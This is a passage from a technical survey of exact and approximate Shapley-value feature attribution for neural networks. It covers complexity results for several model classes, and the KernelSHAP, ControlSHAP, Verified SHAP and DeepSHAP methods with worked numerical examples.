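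Their theorem also covers data sets, but the proof uses uniformly random inputs, which a small data set cannot reproduce. Adding an input with weight +1 to every hidden neuron extends the proof to data sets. We explain the all +1 input relative to the all −1 reference input, and set each neuron's $R$ to allow $k$ mismatches in total. An added input of −1 counts as one mismatch, so changing it to +1 raises the allowed distance from $k - 1$ to $k$. The added input's attribution is positive exactly if some string's largest distance from the reference strings is $k$.

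Such a string exists whenever the closest-string problem has a solution. We can find one by starting from a solution and flipping one bit at a time until the string is the opposite of one of the references. The largest distance starts at $k$ or less, ends at $n$ and changes by at most 1 per flip, so it equals $k$ at some point. Computing baseline values is therefore NP-hard as well, and so is computing interventional values for a data set with a single row.

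### Fixed width and the factor $R^W$

Limiting the width does help, because a narrow first layer needs little memory. Suppose this layer has $W$ neurons and we read the inputs one at a time. For each neuron, we only need to count how many inputs have matched their weights so far, and we can stop counting at $R$. The state is a list of $W$ counters, each with $R + 1$ possible values, so there are at most $(R+1)^W$ states. Marzouk and colleagues write this factor as $R^W$.

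After the last input, the counters show which neurons are active. We can run the remaining layers once for each of the $2^W$ possible patterns. The result is a tensor train with a bond dimension of at most $(R+1)^W$, for which the earlier methods give exact attributions. Marzouk and colleagues state their result in terms of the network's overall width, but this construction limits only the width of the first hidden layer. Later layers can be wide because we only run them forward.

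| Width $W$ | $R = 2$ | $R = 5$ | $R = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 132,651 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 | 345 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 60 million | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 100 | $5 \times 10^{47}$ | $7 \times 10^{77}$ | $6 \times 10^{170}$ |

Since $R$ is at most $n$ for any neuron that can become active, the running time is polynomial in $n$ for each fixed width, but the exponent grows with the width. This puts the problem in the complexity class XP. At width 5, doubling both the number of inputs and $R$ multiplies the number of states by about 32. If $R$ is also bounded, the number of states no longer depends on $n$, and the rest of the calculation takes polynomial time with the same exponent for every width, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

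A large $R$ can also be harmless. If a neuron needs 98 of 100 inputs to match, we can count the mismatches and stop at three. The hardest case is an $R$ near half the number of inputs, which occurs when a neuron's bias is near zero. Marzouk and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who limited $R$ during training to make networks easier to verify.

Binarization matters because it limits the partial sums to a few values. With real-valued weights, every subset of the inputs can give a different sum, and computing exact Shapley values is already intractable for a single logistic unit. The same idea applies to a ReLU recurrent network whose state can take only $N$ values, because we can treat each value as an automaton state. The closest-string network has $m$ rows of units, and the number of its possible states can grow exponentially with $m$.

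### Distance from practical networks

For independent inputs, the exact method takes on the order of $n^2(R+1)^W$ operations, because each state leads to only one new state per input value. With 100 inputs and a budget of $10^{12}$ operations, the first layer can have about 16 neurons if $R = 2$, 10 if $R = 5$ and 4 if $R = 50$. At $R = 50$, the bound $(R+1)^W$ exceeds the $2^{100}$ coalitions of the brute-force table once the layer has 18 neurons. A first layer of 100 neurons, which is modest for an image classifier, is far too large for this budget at all three values of $R$.

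The bound can greatly overstate the number of states a network needs. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) gives a small network with three inputs and three hidden neurons, each with $R = 2$. The bound allows 27 states, but the whole network computes "at most one input is true", which needs only a single counter with three values.

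Their method looks for such simplifications by converting the network into a logical formula and then into a Boolean circuit. In this circuit, at most one input of any OR gate is true at a time, and the inputs of an AND gate never share features. If the features are independent, probabilities add at OR gates and multiply at AND gates, so one pass through the circuit gives the expected output. Computing Shapley values then takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The conversion can take exponential time, but the same circuit works for every input.

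Bertossi and León tested this on a network that classifies blocks of Californian housing as high-value or low-value, and report that computing Shapley values with the circuit was much faster than treating the network as a black box. The network had 13 binary features and one hidden layer of 13 neurons. There are only 8,192 coalitions of 13 features, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works when there are too many coalitions to enumerate. If $R$ were 7 for each neuron, the general bound would be $8^{13}$, or about 550 billion states.

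For ordinary ReLU networks, the bounding method of *Verified SHAP* takes advantage of the fact that they are piecewise linear. Each of its groups of coalitions fixes some features as known or missing. If a group fixes $s$ features besides the one being explained, and $r$ of them are known, the group's total Shapley weight is

$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

For the model $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$, with input (1, 1, 1) and an all-zero reference, the contribution of $x_1$ depends on which other inputs are known. If $x_2$ is known, the ReLU never clips, so $x_1$ always contributes 1. These cases have total weight 1/2. If $x_2$ is missing, $x_1$ contributes 1 when $x_3$ is known (weight 1/6) and 0 when $x_3$ is missing (weight 1/3). The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

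The same kind of model with 20 features needs 20 groups instead of 524,288 coalitions. A network whose ReLUs switch on and off in many combinations may need far more groups, and the worst case remains exponential. *Verified SHAP* reports exact results on search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could handle, so some trained networks are easier than the hardness proofs might suggest.

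### Published results by model, value function and distribution

The table covers attributions for single predictions. "P" means polynomial time, and "blank" means that Marzouk and colleagues left the cell empty in their summary of results. The rows for binarized networks come from their tensor-network paper, which covers only interventional values.

| Model class | Value function | Independent features | Data set | Hidden Markov model |
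|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, regression ensembles, weighted automata | Baseline | P | P | P |
| | Interventional | P | P | P |
| | Conditional | P | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Majority-vote tree ensembles | Baseline | blank | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| | Interventional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| | Conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Sigmoid networks | Baseline | blank | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
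| | Interventional | NP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| | Conditional | NP-hard | blank | NP-hard |
| ReLU recurrent networks | Baseline | blank | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| | Interventional | NP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| | Conditional | NP-hard | blank | NP-hard |
| Binarized networks, one hidden layer | Interventional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Binarized networks, fixed width | Interventional | P | P | P |

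For sigmoid networks, the published table has "NTIME-H" where this one has "coNP-hard". NTIME defines a complexity class only when a time bound is given, and the theorem behind these entries rules out polynomial-time algorithms unless P = coNP.

The blank cells are all settled. Baseline values for a single prediction don't use a distribution, so the hardness results in the other two columns also apply to independent features. The blank conditional cells follow from the earlier vertex-cover argument, in which the model outputs one binary feature. That argument applies because a ReLU recurrent network can store its first symbol and output it at the end, and a steep logistic unit can map one binary feature to two distinct output values, which only rescales the attributions.

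Some of the other entries are weaker than known results. Van den Broeck and colleagues' result for logistic regression implies that computing interventional Shapley values for sigmoid networks is #P-hard even when features are independent. It is also #P-hard for ReLU recurrent networks with independent features, because these networks can compute the thresholded sum used to count number partitions.

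## Using the linear solution to estimate Shapley values of nonlinear models

Exact Shapley values are intractable for most classes of neural network, so practitioners usually estimate them. In a linear model, a feature contributes the same amount, $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, to every coalition, so one coalition is enough to calculate its Shapley value. In a nonlinear model, the contribution varies between coalitions, and greater variation means an estimate needs more samples. The linear solution can reduce this variation or help to bound it.

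### Sampling orders and KernelSHAP

The simplest estimator, Shapley sampling, draws $M$ random orders of the features and averages feature $i$'s contribution over them. The variance of the estimate is the variance of a single contribution divided by $M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. In the earlier logistic regression with two equal weights, each feature raises the probability by 0.381 or 0.101, depending on its position. The standard deviation is 0.14, so 100 orders give a typical error of 0.014. For a linear model the variance is zero, so one order is enough.

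KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders and estimates all the attributions together. It draws coalition $S$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

which favours very small and very large coalitions. It then looks for numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that predict the value of each sampled coalition by simple addition:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Bigl(\sum_{i \in S_m} \phi_i - \bigl[v(S_m) - v(\varnothing)\bigr]\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

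If the sum covers all coalitions with these weights, the solution is the Shapley values. With a sample, it is an estimate.

A linear model satisfies these equations exactly, so $n-1$ independent ones are enough. The linear example with three features had $v(\varnothing) = 10$, $v(\{1\}) = 12$, $v(\{2\}) = 11$ and $v(N) = 15$. The two single-feature coalitions give $\phi_1 = 2$ and $\phi_2 = 1$, and the constraint gives $\phi_3 = 5 - 3 = 2$.

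Both shortcuts require an exact value function. If a program draws one random background row $z$ for each feature order, the contribution of feature $i$ in a linear model is $w_i(x_i - z_i)$. This changes with the row, so the estimates vary between runs even though the model has no interactions.

### Absolute and relative error

Sampling can guarantee a small absolute error for any model with bounded output. If the output lies between 0 and 1, every contribution lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the Shapley value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

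$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Keeping the error within 0.01 with 95% probability takes about 74,000 orders, regardless of the number of features. But that error is too large to be useful when a total change of 1 is divided among 1,000 features. Reducing it to 0.0001 raises the bound to about 740 million orders.

A small relative error, at most $\varepsilon|\phi_i|$, is much harder to guarantee. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for DNF formulas, which are true if at least one of their clauses is true. It proves that no polynomial-time randomised algorithm achieves a relative error of any fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1 with probability 3/4, even if the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, meaning that randomised algorithms can't solve every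 problem in NP in polynomial time.

The proof takes a formula $F$ and adds a new variable $x$ to form "$F$ or $x$". Revealing $x = 1$ guarantees that the output is 1, so $x$ contributes $1 - v(S)$ to coalition $S$. All these contributions are zero exactly when $F$ is true on every input, which is coNP-complete to decide. An estimate with a small relative error must be zero when the true Shapley value is zero and nonzero otherwise, so computing one would decide whether $F$ is true on every input.

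For example, if $F$ is "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or … or $x_{50}$" and all the inputs are 1, the attribution of $x$ is $2^{-51}/51$, or about $10^{-17}$. An estimate of zero has a negligible absolute error but a relative error of 100%.

Arenas and colleagues extend the result to formulas without negation whose clauses have at most two variables. It is easy to check whether such a formula is always true, so they instead use the problem of detecting large cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph where every pair is connected. Each variable stands for a node, and the formula is true if any two selected nodes are not connected. It is false exactly when the selected nodes form a clique, so the attribution of the added variable $x$ is a weighted count of cliques. Replacing each node with many connected copies makes this count exponentially larger for a graph with a large clique. A relative approximation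 could then distinguish graphs with a clique of $m$ nodes from graphs whose cliques all have at most $m/3$ nodes, which is NP-hard.

The attributions in this proof are again tiny. With ten nodes, 100 copies of each and $m = 5$, the attribution is at least about $2^{-511}$ in one case and at most $2^{-791}$ in the other.

The equivalence between Shapley values and expected predictions holds for exact computation but not for approximation. The number of inputs that make a DNF formula true can be approximated efficiently with small relative error. But a Shapley value is built from differences, and the difference between two numbers can have a very large relative error even when each number's relative error is small.

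The zero test also rules out relative approximation of baseline values for a linear classifier with a threshold, unless NP = RP, because deciding whether a voter is a dummy is coNP-complete. Arenas and colleagues prove that ranking features can be hard too, since under standard assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide which of two features in a negation-free DNF formula has the smaller Shapley value.

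### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity, with a known exact value, that we estimate from the same random samples. If its estimate comes out too high, the main estimate is probably off as well, and we can correct it. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, use the Shapley values of a Taylor approximation, which replaces the model near $x$ with a linear or quadratic function. Their estimator, ControlSHAP, is

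$$\hat\phi_i^{\text{CV}} = \hat\phi_i^{\text{model}} - \alpha\,\bigl(\hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}} - \phi_i^{\text{approx}}\bigr), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_i^{\text{model}}, \hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}})}.$$

If the two estimates have correlation $\rho$, the correction multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2$. A correlation of 0.95 removes about 90% of the variance, as would taking ten times as many samples.

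For interventional values, a linear approximation would be of no use when the value function is exact. Its estimate has no sampling error, so there is nothing to compare. Goldwasser and Hooker use the quadratic approximation instead. Let $J_i$ be the first derivatives of $f$ at $x$, $H_{ij}$ the second derivatives and $\Sigma_{ij}$ the covariances of the features. Then

$$\phi_i^{\text{approx}} = J_i\,(x_i - \mu_i) - \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{n} H_{ij}\,\bigl[(x_i - \mu_i)(x_j - \mu_j) + \Sigma_{ij}\bigr].$$

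The first term is the linear formula. The second has a factor of 1/2 because each of the other features is still missing in half of the orders. The covariances between different features belong in the formula only if the missing values come from the same background row. If a program draws the value of each missing feature separately, only $\Sigma_{ii}$ remains.

In the logistic example, suppose ten random orders happen to put $x_1$ first seven times.

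| | Contribution if first | Contribution if second | Average over the ten orders | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.3808 | 0.1012 | 0.2969 | 0.2410 |
| Quadratic approximation | 0.1375 | 0.0694 | 0.1171 | 0.1034 |

The sample overestimates the approximation's attribution by 0.0136. The model's contributions differ by 4.105 times as much as the approximation's, so $\alpha = 4.105$ and the corrected estimate is $0.2969 - 4.105 \times 0.0136 = 0.2410$, which is exact. The correction works even though the approximation's attribution is less than half the true one, because it only requires the model's and the approximation's contributions to be highly correlated. Their correlation is perfect here because two features allow only two contributions, but it usually isn't with more features.

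For conditional values, Goldwasser and Hooker assume Gaussian features and use the linear approximation. The contributions in this approximation vary between coalitions, and the matrix $A$ from the section on correlated features gives its exact attributions, with the model's gradient in place of the weights. Any error in estimating $A$ biases the corrected attributions, and drawing more samples for a particular input does not remove this bias.

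They tested the method on simulated data with ten features and on public data sets about bank marketing, German credit, census income and breast cancer. For 40 inputs per data set, they repeated each estimate 50 times with 1,000 sampled coalitions. The table gives the lowest and highest reduction in variance across the five data sets and both estimators, taking the median over the five features with the largest Shapley values.

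| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% to 94% | 51% to 94% |
| Neural network | −1% to 86% | 40% to 92% |
| Random forest | 4% to 37% | 1% to 56% |

The correction made the variance slightly worse in one of the 60 settings. For a neural network on the credit data, it reduced the average number of changes in rank between two runs from about 60 to 20. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that steep second derivatives make the quadratic approximation less reliable for neural networks. Random forests are step functions without useful derivatives, so the tests used differences over large steps instead, which describe the model only roughly.

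### Bounds from Verified SHAP

*Verified SHAP* computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the Shapley value, whereas sampling gives an estimate with a probable error. It represents a coalition as a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, so the network's input for feature $i$ is $m_i x_i + (1 - m_i) z_i$. To cover many coalitions at once, it lets the undecided entries of the mask take any value from 0 to 1 and computes bounds layer by layer until it reaches the output.

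The method of passing bounds between layers matters even for a linear model. In the three-feature example, the output lies between 10 and 13 without $x_1$ and between 12 and 15 with it. Subtracting these intervals shows only that the contribution of $x_1$ lies between −1 and 5. Linear bound propagation tracks how the output depends on each mask entry, so the terms for $x_2$ and $x_3$ cancel and both bounds on the contribution equal 2.

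The method can therefore finish in its first iteration for a linear model. For a ReLU network, it splits the coalitions into groups, as in the earlier three-input example, and can stop splitting a group once the contribution no longer depends on the undecided mask entries.

The guarantee for linear models applies when the algorithm bounds the contributions of one feature at a time. The printed algorithm handles all the features together by bounding $v(S)$, so the effects of the other features no longer cancel. In the example, $v(S)$ ranges from 10 to 15, so the initial bounds on every attribution are −5 and 5. $v(S)$ varies within any group of coalitions that has an undecided feature with a nonzero effect, so the joint version would have to split a typical linear model into all $2^n$ coalitions to get exact values. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm could avoid this by subtracting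 a linear approximation first and adding its known attributions afterwards.

The experiments ran on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory and used 100 background rows. ExactSHAP, the comparison method, enumerates all coalitions. The "within 10%" column gives the time until every attribution is known to within 10% of the network's output.

| Data set | Features | Hidden units per layer | ExactSHAP | Within 10% | Exact |
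|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 269 s | over 600 s |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

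Enumeration may have been feasible despite running out of memory. For the automobile network, all coalitions and background rows require about 3.4 billion runs, or 6 trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor should do in seconds if the program works in batches. The bounds for 60 features go well beyond what enumeration can do, but a margin of 10% of the output is wide when a feature's average share may be below 2%. In a separate test on one sonar input, the margin fell to 1.13% after 400 seconds. The method found no tight bounds on three other data sets, with 28, 56 and 58 features.

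An image experiment gives stronger evidence. The method explained a convolutional network's score for a handwritten digit, with the blocks of an 8 × 8 grid as players. It found exact baseline values in 34 seconds, although there are $2^{64}$ coalitions. *Verified SHAP* attributes this speed to the value function being constant over many coalitions. The zero reference probably helped, since much of a digit image is already black.

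On the mushroom data, the computation time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, for networks with up to 32,768 hidden units. The activation function mattered more. Exact values took 25 seconds with eight ReLU units and 670 seconds with eight tanh units, whose curves are never exactly linear. For the tanh network, bounds within 1% took 37 seconds.

A single run of KernelSHAP is much faster, but it provides no guarantee. On the mushroom data, 100 runs at the largest sample size that fitted in memory took 346 seconds and were less accurate than the bounds. Exact values also let researchers test estimators on larger problems. In these tests, LeverageSHAP, which samples coalitions with different probabilities, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, which uses a tree model to reduce sampling error, performed well on some data sets and poorly on others.

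### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, applies the linear solution to one layer at a time. It runs the network on the input and on a reference, then works backwards with a multiplier for every connection. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function $g$ whose input is $s$ for the actual example and $s'$ for the reference, it is the average slope between the two points:

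$$\frac{g(s) - g(s')}{s - s'}$$

The method multiplies these numbers along each path and adds the products, as backpropagation does with derivatives. It then multiplies the sum for feature $i$ by $x_i - r_i$ to get that feature's attribution. For interventional values, it averages the attributions over several references.

Each step is exact for its own layer, because a linear layer follows the linear formula and an activation function has only one input. The attributions add up to the correct total. For a first-order linear recurrent network, the procedure matches the backward recursion and gives exact Shapley values. In a nonlinear network, the average slope is computed only from the full input and the full reference, but the Shapley value also depends on the coalitions in between.

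A single ReLU unit is enough to show the difference. Both models below have input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0).

| Model | Shapley values | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$ | 0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

In the first model, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepSHAP treats the unit as linear with slope 1. But if only $x_2$ is known, the ReLU's input is −1 and its output stays at 0, so $x_2$ contributes 0 when it is added first. It contributes −1 when added second, which makes its true Shapley value −0.5.

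In the second model, the ReLU's input is −0.5 at both points. The formula for the slope would divide by zero, so software uses the derivative instead. The derivative is 0 here, so both features get attributions of 0. Yet with $x_1$ alone, the output is 0.5. DeepSHAP misses this because it never evaluates that coalition.

DeepSHAP's errors can also be small. For a logistic regression, it amounts to rescaling the log-odds attributions, which was off by only about 0.01 per feature in the earlier example. Its main advantage is speed, since each reference takes two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of the number of features. However, averaging over more references reduces only the noise from the choice of background rows and leaves the approximation error in place, whereas sampling more feature orders brings a sampling estimate closer to the Shapley value.
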